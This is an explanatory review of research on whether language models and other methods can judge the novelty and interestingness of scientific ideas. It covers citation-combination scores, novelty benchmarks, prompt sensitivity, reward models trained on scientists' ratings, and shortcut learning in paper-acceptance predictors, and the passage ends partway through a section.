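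People can also read the same criteria differently. When 30 experienced editors rated articles for *Public Service Algorithm* (2025), they interpreted terms such as "diversity" and "forward looking" in different ways even after the researchers had refined the guidelines.

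## Can a model tell whether an idea is new?

Words such as "diversity" leave editors room to disagree, whereas "new" seems to be a matter of fact, which depends on whether somebody has already published the idea. The text of the idea doesn't contain that fact. Suppose a funder receives identical proposals in 2020 and 2026, and another team published the idea in 2023. The right verdict would change from new to not new. Whether the proposal is clear, or its methods sound, doesn't depend on the date in this way.

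A model can't learn to recognise novelty from labelled proposals alone. It also needs to know what people had published when each proposal arrived. Examples can still teach the model how much an idea has to differ from earlier work to count as new, which matters because almost every idea resembles an earlier one.

### Counting unusual combinations

Before language models, researchers measured novelty from reference lists. They assumed that new ideas mostly combine old ones, so a paper that cites two literatures that people seldom cite together probably contains something new. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, applied this idea to 17.9 million papers. For each pair of journals, they counted how often papers cited both. They then shuffled the citations by computer, keeping the number that each paper made and received, to see how often the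 pair would appear by chance. The score of a pair is

z = (actual count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

Suppose papers cite a chemistry journal and an ecology journal together 12 times in a year, and shuffling gives an average of 40 with a standard deviation of 7. Then z = (12 − 40) / 7 = −4, so the pair is rarer than expected by chance. If two chemistry journals appear together 1,300 times, and shuffling gives an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, then z = 120.

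Suppose a paper has five references, four to different chemistry journals and one to the ecology journal. Six of its ten journal pairs are within chemistry and four cross the fields. If the six all score 120 and the four all score −4, the paper's median is 120 and its 10th percentile is −4. The median is high even for the 1990s, when half of all papers had medians above 99.5, so most of the paper is very conventional. The negative 10th percentile shows that it also contains something unusual.

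Papers with this mixture were the most likely to be highly cited. The table gives the share of papers from 1990 to 2000 that were among the 5% most cited after eight years.

| | 10th percentile below zero | 10th percentile above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Median in the upper half | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Median in the lower half | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The measure depends only on the reference list, so a new proof that cites the usual journals counts as conventional, and a routine study that borrows a statistical test from a distant field may count as unusual. Authors also disguise novelty. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although his new calculus had been important in developing them. Lin, Evans and Wu (2022) distinguish unusual combinations from disruption, which happens when later papers cite a work instead of the work it built on. Disruption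 is closer to what people mean by a breakthrough, but nobody can measure it when the work is published.

### Why the usual labels undervalue novelty

*Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs that were harder to combine. According to a digest by the NBER, an American economics research organisation, 11% of papers were novel. The digest's example of such a combination is Leo Szilard, a nuclear physicist who applied his expertise to biology and the cloning of cells.

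The researchers report on Social Science Space that highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% in their field and year. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of this, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance. In their summary for the LSE, they write that moderately novel papers were significantly more likely to be top cited only after at least nine years. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors 18% lower than those of comparable papers.

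Citation counts and journal prestige therefore both tend to undervalue novel work. Tong and colleagues trained their judge on citation counts, and Gong and colleagues trained theirs on journal prestige, so held-out tests that use the same labels can't reveal this bias.

### Asking a language model for a grade

Language models can take the idea itself as input and have already been trained on a good deal of the literature. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, tested how well this lets them judge novelty. Their benchmark, RINoBench, comes from 6,410 submissions to ICLR 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave separate scores for novelty. Schopf and Färber kept papers whose reviewers' novelty scores differed by at most one point, and had a language model rewrite each as a short idea with a problem, an objective and a proposed solution. After further checks, 1,381 ideas remained,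 each with a grade from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative) and about 25 titles and abstracts of related work.

Seven models graded the 277 test ideas after reading the related work and a description of each grade. The main measure was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the five grades so that a rare grade counts as much as a common one. GPT-5 scored highest at 17.2, and Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest at 9.5. Drawing grades at random, in proportion to how common they are, would score about 20. The models' grades were off by 0.93 to 1.04 points on average, whereas answering "3" every time would be off by 0.86.

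Most of the models' grades were 3s and 4s, and none of the models gave a 1 to any of the 15 test ideas that deserved it. Yet their written reasons looked good. GPT-5 mentioned about 90% of the overlaps with earlier work that reviewers had pointed out, and 86% of the new elements. Schopf and Färber conclude that the models reason much like experts but fail to turn their reasoning into the right grade.

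GPT-5 may have covered most of the reviewers' points simply because it listed so many overlaps and new elements, including many that the reviewers had not mentioned. A model that lists every similarity and difference can do this even if it cannot identify the ones that matter, and the grade depends on those.

The labels are also part of the problem. Reviewers scored "novelty and significance" together, so a new but unimportant idea could get a low grade. Schopf and Färber later built the five-point scale from the averaged scores, so the models followed different descriptions from the ones the reviewers used. A model could rank the ideas well and still predict the wrong grades, and neither measure tests ranking.

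### Reading the grade from inside the model

Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, found the same crowding in later models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 15.1. They suspected that a model's internal state contains a better judgment than the grade it writes down, and tried to extract it in three steps:

1. The model reasons about an idea using descriptions of the grades, without seeing or writing any numbers.
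2. A simple classifier predicts the grade from the model's internal numerical state at the last word fragment of its reasoning. The classifier learned to do this from the 1,104 training ideas.
3. The researchers add the description of the predicted grade to the model's text, and the model writes its justification to fit.

Across nine open models, this method scored 22.3% higher on average than the best alternative for each model, and it beat fine-tuning every time. But in absolute terms the gain was about four points. The nine scores ranged from 20.0 to 25.2 and averaged about 22, barely above the 20 expected from random draws.

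Even the last two points may be partly luck. Schopf and colleagues read the internal state at ten positions and chose the end of the reasoning because it worked best, but they compared the positions on the same 277 ideas they used for their results. At the start of the reasoning, the average was already about 20. The classifier also learns from the training ideas how common each grade is, so it could spread its answers over all five grades even if the model's state contained nothing about novelty. The method does correct the crowding, but it gives little evidence that the model's state contains a judgment of novelty that is missing from its answers.

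### Judging machine-written questions

Developers mostly want novelty judges for ideas written by other models. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, studied research questions, which are easier to compare than whole proposals. They used language models to reconstruct 1,434 questions behind 746 recent computer science papers. For each one, other models read the background papers and wrote five questions of their own.

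Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, on whether they addressed a gap, and on non-obviousness. For 50 cases, two experts also judged whether the authors' question or the best of GPT-5.5's five was less obvious, without knowing where each came from.

| | GPT-5.5's question | Authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
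| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, but with the models in only 22% to 40%.

Taking the best of five gives GPT-5.5 an advantage. If all six questions were equally good and a judge scored them at random, with no ties, one of the five would score highest 83% of the time. So the model judges may have been unable to tell the questions apart, rather than preferring machine-written ones. This advantage can't explain the experts' verdicts, since it works against the authors. A preference for human prose can't explain them either, because Gemini had worded the authors' questions too.

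The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were small variations on a background paper, so Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the two models which of two questions was less tied to a single source. The models chose the authors' question in 82% and 90% of the cases. Always choosing the authors' question would have matched the first expert's choices 78% of the time and the second expert's 56%. The models' answers matched less often, 72% to 76% for the first expert and 46% to 50% for the second, though Sinhahajari and colleagues present this as strong agreement. The check shows that machine-written questions are narrower on average, but it does not help predict which of two questions an expert would find less obvious.

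With a less restrictive prompt, Gemini wrote broader questions, which it scored as no narrower than the authors'. The experts still preferred the authors' question in 62% and 56% of 50 new cases. Gemini's originality scores for its own questions fell from 2.39 to 1.90, so it may have been scoring questions as more original because they contained specific detail.

### The same ideas with a different prompt

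In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's verdict on novelty depends on how the question is asked. They selected two groups of papers from ICLR 2026. The first was 154 accepted papers, rated in the top tenth of their area, whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The second was 145 rejected papers, rated in the bottom tenth of their area, whose originality most reviewers had disputed and none had praised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 154 more ideas, given only the research area.

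Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each generated idea was less novel than the praised human idea they paired it with. To check this, they gave a computer science professor 30 pairs, including 25 that the best judge had got wrong. The professor chose the human idea every time.

Six models picked the more novel idea in each pair, three times with the ideas in each order. In the table, a tie counts as half right, so guessing gives 50%. The standard prompt includes a definition of novelty and an instruction not to credit haphazard combinations of known methods. The other two prompts are short and nearly identical. In one, the models are told that conference reviewers judged one idea novel and the other not, and are asked which was judged novel. In the other, the models are asked which idea is novel, with no mention of reviewers.

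| Judge | Two human ideas, standard prompt | Human and generated, standard prompt | Human and generated, "judged novel" | Human and generated, "is novel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.2% | 57.1% | 66.2% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.5% | 72.1% | 95.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 88.0% | 100.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.0% | 66.6% | 82.5% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.4% | 77.3% | 84.4% | 78.2% |
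| GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 80.5% | 94.8% | 45.8% |

The judges did fairly well at comparing two human ideas, far better than the RINoBench results would suggest. Comparing extremes is easier than choosing among five grades. The praised ideas also came from much better papers overall, so a judge that recognised strong work without considering novelty would do well on this test.

Five of the six judges did worse when one idea in the pair was machine-written, and the prompt mattered much more on those pairs. Leaving the reviewers out of the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 94.8% to slightly below chance and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. At least one of two opposite verdicts on the same pair must be wrong, so these changes show that GPT-5.4 made errors even if the labels are unreliable. On pairs of human ideas, the same change lowered its accuracy by only about seven points, so a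 developer who had tested it on published papers would have thought it reliable.

Mentioning reviewers may help because it lets a judge pick out the real submission rather than judging novelty, since nobody had reviewed the generated ideas. Sternlicht and colleagues tried to remove differences in style by rewriting every idea as a purpose and a mechanism, and the prompts still had the same effects. But a judge can also tell where an idea came from by its content.

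These effects could change the conclusion of a study that compares two idea generators. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred ideas from Opus 4.5 to its own in 38.3% of pairs with the standard prompt and in 66.9% with the prompt that mentions reviewers.

### Giving the judge the literature

If an idea's novelty depends on earlier work, showing that work to the judge might improve its judgments. Sternlicht and colleagues added five abstracts of related papers to each idea. On pairs that included a generated idea, this raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 10.7 points each but made no clear difference for the other four judges. On pairs of human ideas, it made no clear difference for any of the six judges.

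They then examined ten single ideas that GPT-5.4 had judged correctly without the abstracts and wrongly with them. When each part of an idea appeared in some retrieved paper, the model dismissed the idea as a combination of existing parts, even where reviewers had praised the combination. When no retrieved paper contained the whole idea, the model called it novel, although it had previously recognised the parts as familiar. The instruction to judge novelty relative to the papers provided probably encouraged both errors.

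More searching did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model that could search the web without limit, reached a macro-F1 of 78 on single ideas, where only two answers are possible. Opus 4.6 scored 11 points higher with five abstracts, at a tenth of the cost.

Purpose-built judges did even worse. The Idea Novelty Checker, from *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025), collects a broad set of papers, filters and re-ranks them, and compares the idea with the best matches. Running on Opus 4.6, it scored 56.0 on human ideas, while a single plain prompt to the same model scored 78.2. Several of the checker's creators also worked on the study that reports these scores.

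Searching may help more than these tests show. The searches covered only papers published at least six months before the conference deadline, so they could not find the most recent competing papers. The human ideas also came from the best and worst submissions, so a judge could often answer without knowing the literature. Searching should help most when two ideas are equally well developed and somebody has already published one of them.

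*LigBench* (2026) relies more on calculation. Its novelty score gives 70% of the weight to how little an idea resembles retrieved papers and 30% to a language model's rating. Sinhahajari and colleagues' results suggest that this could backfire. They measured how similar each question was in meaning to its background papers, and the authors' questions were slightly more similar (0.61) than GPT-5.5's (0.59). A score that rewarded low similarity would therefore have favoured GPT-5.5's questions, which the experts liked less.

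### Knowledge, calibration or the concept

Missing knowledge probably isn't the main cause of these failures. RINoBench gave the models the related work, and Schopf and Färber kept an idea only if it and the related work supported the reviewers' reasons. The models still graded no better than chance. Poor calibration is part of the cause, since the models avoid the lowest and highest grades, but Think-Probe-Respond removed much of that avoidance and the grades improved little.

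The harder problem is deciding how much difference counts. Combining two known methods may be a new idea or a routine exercise, and the word "novel" doesn't distinguish between them. When Sternlicht and colleagues deleted the standard prompt's warnings about this, every judge lost 5 to 13 points on pairs with a generated idea. Some of the apparent failure to detect novelty therefore came from not telling the model which kind to look for. Examples ought to be a good way to convey such a standard, but the 1,104 in RINoBench were not enough, perhaps because their labels mixed novelty with significance.

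Models may be better suited to a narrower task, which is to find the closest earlier paper and state what the new idea adds to it. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system along these lines that extracts a submission's content, retrieves and summarises related work, and compares the two point by point. *NovBench* tests written assessments of this kind on 1,684 pairs of papers and reviews, scoring them for relevance, correctness, coverage and clarity. An expert can check the comparison by reading the earlier paper, and then decide whether the difference is large enough to matter.

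## Can a model learn what individual scientists find interesting?

Two experts may agree on what an idea adds to earlier work but disagree about whether that addition is interesting. Citations and acceptances hide such disagreements because they combine several people's reactions. A more direct approach is to ask one scientist to rate an idea and test whether a model can predict that rating.

### Proposals written for one reader

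*Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024; published in *PNAS* in November 2026) describes SciMuse, a system that writes research proposals for particular scientists. SciMuse uses a knowledge graph, a network of 123,128 scientific concepts. The graph links two concepts if they appear together in the title or abstract of any of 58 million papers, and each link records the citation counts of the papers where they do.

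Each proposal described a joint project between the person rating it and an unnamed colleague, both leaders of research groups at Germany's Max Planck Society. GPT-4 wrote each proposal from the titles of up to seven recent papers by each leader. For a third of the proposals, GPT-4 also received two concepts, one from each leader's work, that a forecasting model predicted would attract many citations if combined. For another third, the two concepts were random, and for the rest, GPT-4 received only the titles.

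In all, 110 group leaders gave 4,451 ratings from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). The average was 2.40 and the most common rating was 1, but 24.9% of the proposals received a 4 or 5. Gu and Krenn take a high rating to mean that an idea deserves further thought, not that the leader would drop other work for it.

The average is probably low because group leaders are hard to interest. Seven PhD students wrote proposals for six of the leaders, with ten minutes for each and no internet. The leaders gave a 4 or 5 to 29.1% of the students' proposals, 25.0% of GPT-4's and 32.5% of those from the newer GPT-5.2. The samples were too small to tell whether these rates really differ.

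Supplying concepts did not make the proposals more interesting. The share rated 4 or 5 was 23.3% with concepts expected to be highly cited, 25.2% with random concepts and 26.2% with titles alone. These differences could be due to chance, but frequently cited concepts raised the citation forecast and were associated with lower ratings. So a judge trained on citations, such as SciJudge, may be a poor guide to what scientists find interesting.

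Gu and Krenn then tried to predict which of the 2,996 proposals with supplied concepts would get a 4 or 5. They trained a small neural network on the leaders' ratings, using 25 properties of the concepts in the graph and none of the proposal's text. They also had language models compare proposals two at a time, without seeing any ratings, and pick the one that would interest its reader more. They used tens of thousands of these picks to rank the proposals.

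| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Top five proposals rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on ratings | 63.2% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 67.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.4% | 41.0% |
| Guessing | 50% | about 24% |

Accuracy here is the chance that a judge ranks a proposal rated 4 or 5 above one rated lower. All three judges did better than guessing, and a leader who read only the top five proposals would find about twice as many interesting ones as in a random five.

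Some of the network's success may come from recognising the leader who rated a proposal rather than the idea in it. Some leaders probably give 4s often and others hardly ever do. Gu and Krenn split the proposals at random, so the same leader's ratings could appear in both the training and the test set. The network could then learn that proposals with a certain leader's concepts usually score well. GPT-4o did not have this advantage, and differences in generosity made its task harder. Comparing proposals only with others rated by the same leader would remove the problem.

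### What authors think of hypotheses about their own puzzles

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* makes that kind of comparison on a larger scale, starting from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model reduced each preprint to a scientific puzzle and its background, leaving out the authors' hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses to solve the puzzles.

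Each author received five of these hypotheses and rated each from 1 to 9 on its novelty, its feasibility, how likely it was to be true, and how willing they would be to pursue it. Feasibility meant whether someone could design a concrete experiment to test the hypothesis. After a comprehension test and checks for careless answers, there were 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 authors. Only about 6% of the invited scientists took part, though they resembled those who did not in age, output and citations. They also knew that AI had written the hypotheses, which may have affected their ratings.

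The title refers to two findings. Every model was less likely than human authors to propose that an expected effect would be absent, and human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers. Models also seldom gave a hypothesis a low score when they acted as judges.

The researchers prompted three models to rate ideas with the same rubric the authors had used: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. The correlation between a model's ratings and the authors' never exceeded 0.35 for any quality. The models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the authors rated weak ideas harshly. Explicitly encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely helped. Adding an author's own hypotheses to the prompt, so that the model could take that author's view, improved the correlations in most settings, but none rose above 0.35.

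### A reward model trained on the ratings

The researchers next turned the ratings into pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had scored differently, and trained a reward model with 14 billion parameters on them. They added a term to the Bradley–Terry penalty so that large differences in rating count for more:

penalty = −log σ(d − λm)

Here d is how much higher the model scores the hypothesis that the scientist preferred, m is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, and λ sets how much that gap counts. The function σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). If d = 1 and λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.34 when the ratings differ by one point and 0.47 when they differ by five. Training therefore pushes the model to score two hypotheses further apart when the scientist rated them very differently. The model's prompt also contained the scientist's own hypotheses.

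The table gives pairwise accuracy. Skywork is an existing reward model that had not learned from these ratings.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring separately | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Skywork (Qwen3-8B version) | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
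| New reward model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| New reward model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The test contained only pairs that the scientist had rated differently, so a judge that gave both hypotheses the same score was always wrong. Scores below 50% therefore don't mean that the judges had the order backwards. For example, a judge that ties on 40% of the pairs and is right on 60% of the rest scores 36%. Asking the judges to compare the two hypotheses directly removed the ties.

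Much of the reward model's advantage disappears when prompted judges compare hypotheses directly instead of scoring each one separately. The researchers report an improvement of up to 27% over the strongest alternatives, or 14 percentage points on average, but those alternatives used separate scores. Against o4-mini Deep Research making direct comparisons, the biology model leads by about 6 points on average and the social science model by about 4. This comparison is rough because the o4-mini figures cover all four fields together. The prompted judges' direct comparisons were also unstable, changing when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or asked which was worse instead of which was better. Training therefore produced a steadier judge that was modestly more accurate than 2025 models, though newer models might close the gap.

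The reward model also exceeded the study's human benchmark, the 61.0% agreement between independent conference reviewers. But those reviewers scored whole papers, mostly in computer science, that they had not written. Only one person rated each hypothesis in the survey, so nobody knows how often two scientists would have agreed. The highest agreement that a model of one person's taste could reach depends on how often that person would make the same choice again, and nobody in the survey was asked twice.

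### Transfer between qualities and fields

The researchers also trained models on one quality at a time and tested them on the others. These are the results in biology:

| Trained on | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty only | 64.4% | 44.9% | 49.1% |
| Feasibility only | 45.9% | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| Probability only | 62.1% | 44.5% | 69.6% |
| All three | 63.1% | 56.7% | 64.2% |

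A model trained to judge novelty did worse than chance at judging feasibility, and its accuracy fell to 40.8% in medicine. These models produce finely graded scores that rarely tie, so accuracy below 50% here means that the model tends to reverse the feasibility ranking. The hypotheses it scored as more novel were often those that authors thought were harder to test. Using a novelty judge as a general measure of quality would therefore tend to favor less feasible work.

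Puzzlingly, the model trained on probability predicted novelty almost as well as the model trained on novelty did, but the novelty model could not predict probability. If authors tended to find the same hypotheses novel and probable, each model should be able to predict both. This is a reason not to rely heavily on any single figure in the table.

A model trained on all three qualities, which scores each separately, did about as well as the specialised models in most cases. In biology, it fell furthest behind them on probability.

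The evidence on transfer between fields is indirect, because the researchers did not test any field's model on another field. They compared models trained on one field with a general model trained on all four. The biology model beat the general one by 3 to 6 points in biology, which suggests that biologists have some standards of their own. In chemistry, which supplied only 3% of the preprints, the general model beat the chemistry model on every quality. On feasibility, its accuracy was 59.1%, compared with 47.6%.

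Ratings from other fields therefore seem to help where a field has few of its own, which is what we would expect if scientists across fields share some standards. But the chemistry model was right on only 56% of its own training pairs, so it had hardly learned anything. The researchers used the same training settings for every field in this comparison, and other settings worked better for chemistry. With better settings, some of the benefit from other fields' ratings may disappear.

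### What the raters rewarded

The researchers compared each author's five hypotheses with one another to find out what the raters favoured. An extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 points more willingness to pursue a hypothesis, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. At these rates, a hypothesis that seems one point less likely to be true has to seem about 2.6 points more novel to be equally attractive. Probability mattered more in biology and medicine than in the social sciences, perhaps because failed experiments cost more there.

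The authors also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. The researchers measured resemblance with a similarity score that is 1 for texts with the same meaning. When a hypothesis scored 0.2 higher on similarity, authors rated it about 0.7 points higher for probability and 0.5 higher for feasibility, but 0.6 lower for novelty. Their willingness to pursue it rose by nearly half a point in total, and more than half of that rise remained after accounting for the three ratings.

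Authors' preference for hypotheses similar to their own is partly reasonable. They choose their hypotheses based on evidence, sometimes including unpublished results, so a similar hypothesis may be more likely to be true. They also have the skills and equipment to test it. The group leaders who rated SciMuse's proposals similarly gave lower ratings when the proposed colleague worked in a more distant field. Gu and Krenn can't tell whether the leaders disliked distant combinations as such or preferred topics close to their own.

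The reward model could easily copy this leaning, because its prompt contains the author's own hypotheses. It could raise the probability score of anything that resembles them, and its scores would then agree better with the held-out ratings. That might be useful to a scientist looking for a next project. But if a funder used the same model, each applicant's taste would favour more of what the applicant already does, which could narrow research.

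The question raters answer also affects which leanings a model learns. Senior scientists were less willing than junior scientists to pursue the AI-written hypotheses, although both groups gave them similar ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. A model trained on willingness ratings would learn that reluctance, but the reward model probably didn't learn it because it was trained only on the three quality ratings.

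### One shared taste or many?

Neither SciMuse nor the survey can show how much of a scientist's taste other scientists share, because only one person rated each idea. In studies of mathematics problems and photographs, several people rated each item, so those studies can separate shared preferences from individual ones, although their raters were not research scientists.

In *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025), 63 people with college-level mathematics rated how interesting competition-style problems were, from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same 18 problems many times each. The squared correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was between 0.48 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect prediction. Between the average ratings of two random halves of the human group, it was 0.72. Half a group gives a noisier average than the whole group, so a model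 can exceed 0.72 without predicting people's ratings better than other people do. One of the problems was "What is 28 + 13?", and the easy contrast between problems like that and the rest probably raised all these figures.

The models were much worse at matching the spread of people's ratings. Mishra and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points each rating would have to move to turn one set into the other. Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, while a model rates it 50 three times. The averages are identical, but the distance is (30 + 0 + 30) / 3 = 20. Ratings from two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart on average. The models' ratings were between 12.4 and 21.9 points from the human ratings. Mistral 7B, one of the smallest models, came closest.

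Combining ratings from three Mistral models and OpenAI's o3 reduced the distance to 9.07, about the same as between the two human halves. This does not mean the combination had learned individual tastes. Its ratings vary because each model samples its answers at random and because the models differ, and neither kind of variation identifies which student will enjoy which problem.

Even when models match people's average ratings of interest, they may be using difficulty as a stand-in. The reasoning models' ratings of interest and difficulty were almost interchangeable, with a squared correlation of 0.9 or more, compared with an average of 0.47 among people. The match also did not hold for problems written by language models, where the best judge's correlation with people's ratings was only 0.34, which could be due to chance.

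In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) asked five people which of two everyday photographs interested them more, for each of 2,500 pairs. At least four of the five agreed on 56.3% of the pairs, compared with the 37.5% expected if they had chosen at random, so their tastes overlapped, but only partly. GPT-4o matched the majority on 73.8% of the pairs where at least four agreed and 56.5% of the others. Participants earned one cent per answer, so carelessness probably explains some of the disagreement.

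Abdullahu and Grabner also told GPT-4o to answer as a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, and in one of two age groups. GPT-4o made the same choices under all eight descriptions on the 116 pairs where the order of the photographs did not affect its answers. A short description of a person seems too little to make a model choose as that person would.

Whether a model should learn a shared taste or individual tastes depends on its use. A system that suggests projects to one scientist should predict that scientist's ratings. For a funder, an average seems more natural, but it can hide the most promising choice. Suppose ten scientists give two proposals scores out of nine. All ten give the first a 6, while five give the second a 9 and five give it a 2. The first has the higher average, 6 against 5.5, but only the second has five people eager to work on it. The funder would need to know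 why the other five rated it so low. If they saw a fatal flaw, the average is the better guide, but if the subject just bored them, their ratings matter much less.

However, it is hard to collect enough ratings from one person to learn their taste. Each author in the survey rated five hypotheses, which gives at most four training pairs, and even SciMuse's group leaders rated no more than 48 proposals each. Fan, Wang and colleagues' method needs fewer ratings from each person, because it learns only how a researcher weighs six fixed criteria. But if two researchers value novelty equally and disagree about which proposal is novel, the method can't represent their disagreement. The survey suggests that such disagreements are common, since authors' ratings of novelty depended on how closely a hypothesis resembled their own.

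## Does learned taste go beyond surface features?

A judge that simply rewards ideas resembling a scientist's own work relies on a feature that correlates with the label instead of assessing the ideas. Machine learning researchers call this shortcut learning. The rules of thumb that models drew from examples in *TASTE* may also be shortcuts.

### Three judges with the same score

Suppose that in each pair of abstracts in an editor's archive, only one uses a fashionable term, such as "agentic". The editor chose that abstract in 80% of the pairs. One judge decides by the term alone and always picks the abstract that has it. A second ignores the term, assesses the ideas, and matches the editor's choice 80% of the time. A third goes by the term in half the pairs and assesses the ideas in the rest.

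| Test set | Goes by the term | Assesses the ideas | Does each half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random held-out pairs | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Both abstracts use the term | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Only the rejected abstract uses the term | 0% | 80% | 40% |

Accuracy on the random held-out pairs doesn't distinguish these judges, but accuracy on the other two sets does. Real tests are harder to interpret because two abstracts that share a topic are often also closer in quality. Even a judge that assesses ideas will therefore do worse on matched pairs. A drop in accuracy is most informative when other judges have been tested on the same pairs.

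Researchers have used six kinds of test to separate judgment from shortcuts.

| Test | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Both items share a topic, author or date | The pairs may also be closer in quality |
| Rewritten style | The wording changes and the idea stays the same | Rewriting can change the idea |
| Stripped text | Names, results or framing disappear | A good judge may need what is missing |
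| Later years | The judge sees papers newer than its training data | Many shortcuts last for years |
| Other proxies | Review scores replace citations, for example | Both proxies may share a bias |
| Planted bad ideas | Flawed or already published ideas go in with the rest | It covers only the planted kinds of flaw |

Tong and colleagues used matched pairs to control for author and topic when testing SciJudge, while Gong and colleagues stripped the pitches down to shorter versions. Each test can detect only the shortcuts it prevents a judge from using. Matching pairs by topic, for example, would not reveal that a judge favours long abstracts.

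### Judging papers by how they look

Huang (2018), in *Deep Paper Gestalt*, trained an image classifier to judge computer vision papers by surface features alone. Huang arranged the first eight pages of each paper in a grid and shrank the result to 224 by 224 pixels, too small to read. Rejected papers were not public, so Huang used workshop papers instead. After training on papers from 2013 to 2017, the classifier correctly labeled about 92% of the 1,225 papers from 2018. However, labeling every paper a main-conference paper would have scored 80%, because 978 of them were.

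Heat maps showed that the classifier often rejected papers because the last page was not full or the first page had no figure. It gave *Deep Paper Gestalt* a 97.4% probability of being a bad paper. When Huang left the page headers in the images, accuracy rose to 100%, because the headers differed between conference and workshop papers. The perfect score made this leak obvious, but a leak that added only five percentage points would be easy to miss.

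*PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) found similar leaks in newer datasets. In a dataset used by the AI Scientist project, every accepted paper showed its authors' names, compared with 0.6% of rejected papers. In DeepReviewer's data for 2024, 78.7% of accepted papers and 41.2% of rejected papers contained LaTeX source code. With equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, a rule that accepted only the papers with source code would be right about 69% of the time. DeepReviewer does not seem to depend on this leak, since its larger version still reached 64.9% on Konan and colleagues' cleaned papers.

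To build their own dataset, they removed names, acknowledgments and code links, and used equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. They dropped ICLR 2024 because only the final versions of its accepted papers were public, and the layout revealed the decision even with the names blanked out. In their second dataset, from arXiv, a paper counts as rejected if it uses a conference's template but never appeared in the proceedings.

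| Predictor | ICLR | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Simple counts, such as length and references | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Best general model, prompted | 65.6% | 68.5% |
| Model trained on text | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Model trained on page images | 68.3% | 77.5% |

Konan and colleagues estimate that noise in acceptance decisions would limit any predictor to about 80% accuracy. On ICLR papers, simple counts account for 11 of the 18 points by which the best model beats guessing. Length was the most useful count, and longer papers were more likely to be accepted. A longer paper may report more experiments, so length is not purely superficial. But the ICLR files include revisions that authors made after reading their reviews. If encouraging reviews led authors to add more, length would partly reveal the decision the model is supposed to predict.

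A paper's appearance seems to matter too. Konan and colleagues squeezed about ten pages into a single image, which reduced the share of text that the untrained model could read from about 80% to 30%. After training on these images, the model's accuracy was 66.1%, only 2.2 points lower than with separate pages. Some of the text was still readable, so they only conjecture that the model uses a paper's overall look.

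### Rewriting an idea without changing it

Page images mix appearance with content, but Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to vary the two separately in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*. They took 600 ideas from published papers and had a language model write 15 versions of each. Some changed only the style, by making the text wordier, grander or more confident, or by stressing novelty or applications. Others changed the substance. A "hollow" version kept the persuasive language but removed the supporting content, a "flawed" one had weak logic, and an "enriched" one had more substance. Mixed versions did both, for example by stating a flawed idea with great confidence.

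Ji and colleagues measured the effect of style as

style shift = average of |score of the restyled version − score of a plain paraphrase|

Across four general-purpose models, the average shift was 0.57 points. This overstates the bias, because the formula takes absolute values and so counts random variation in a judge's scores as a style effect. The shift was largest for clarity, at 1.19 points, but some of that may not be bias, since a wordy rewrite may really be less clear.

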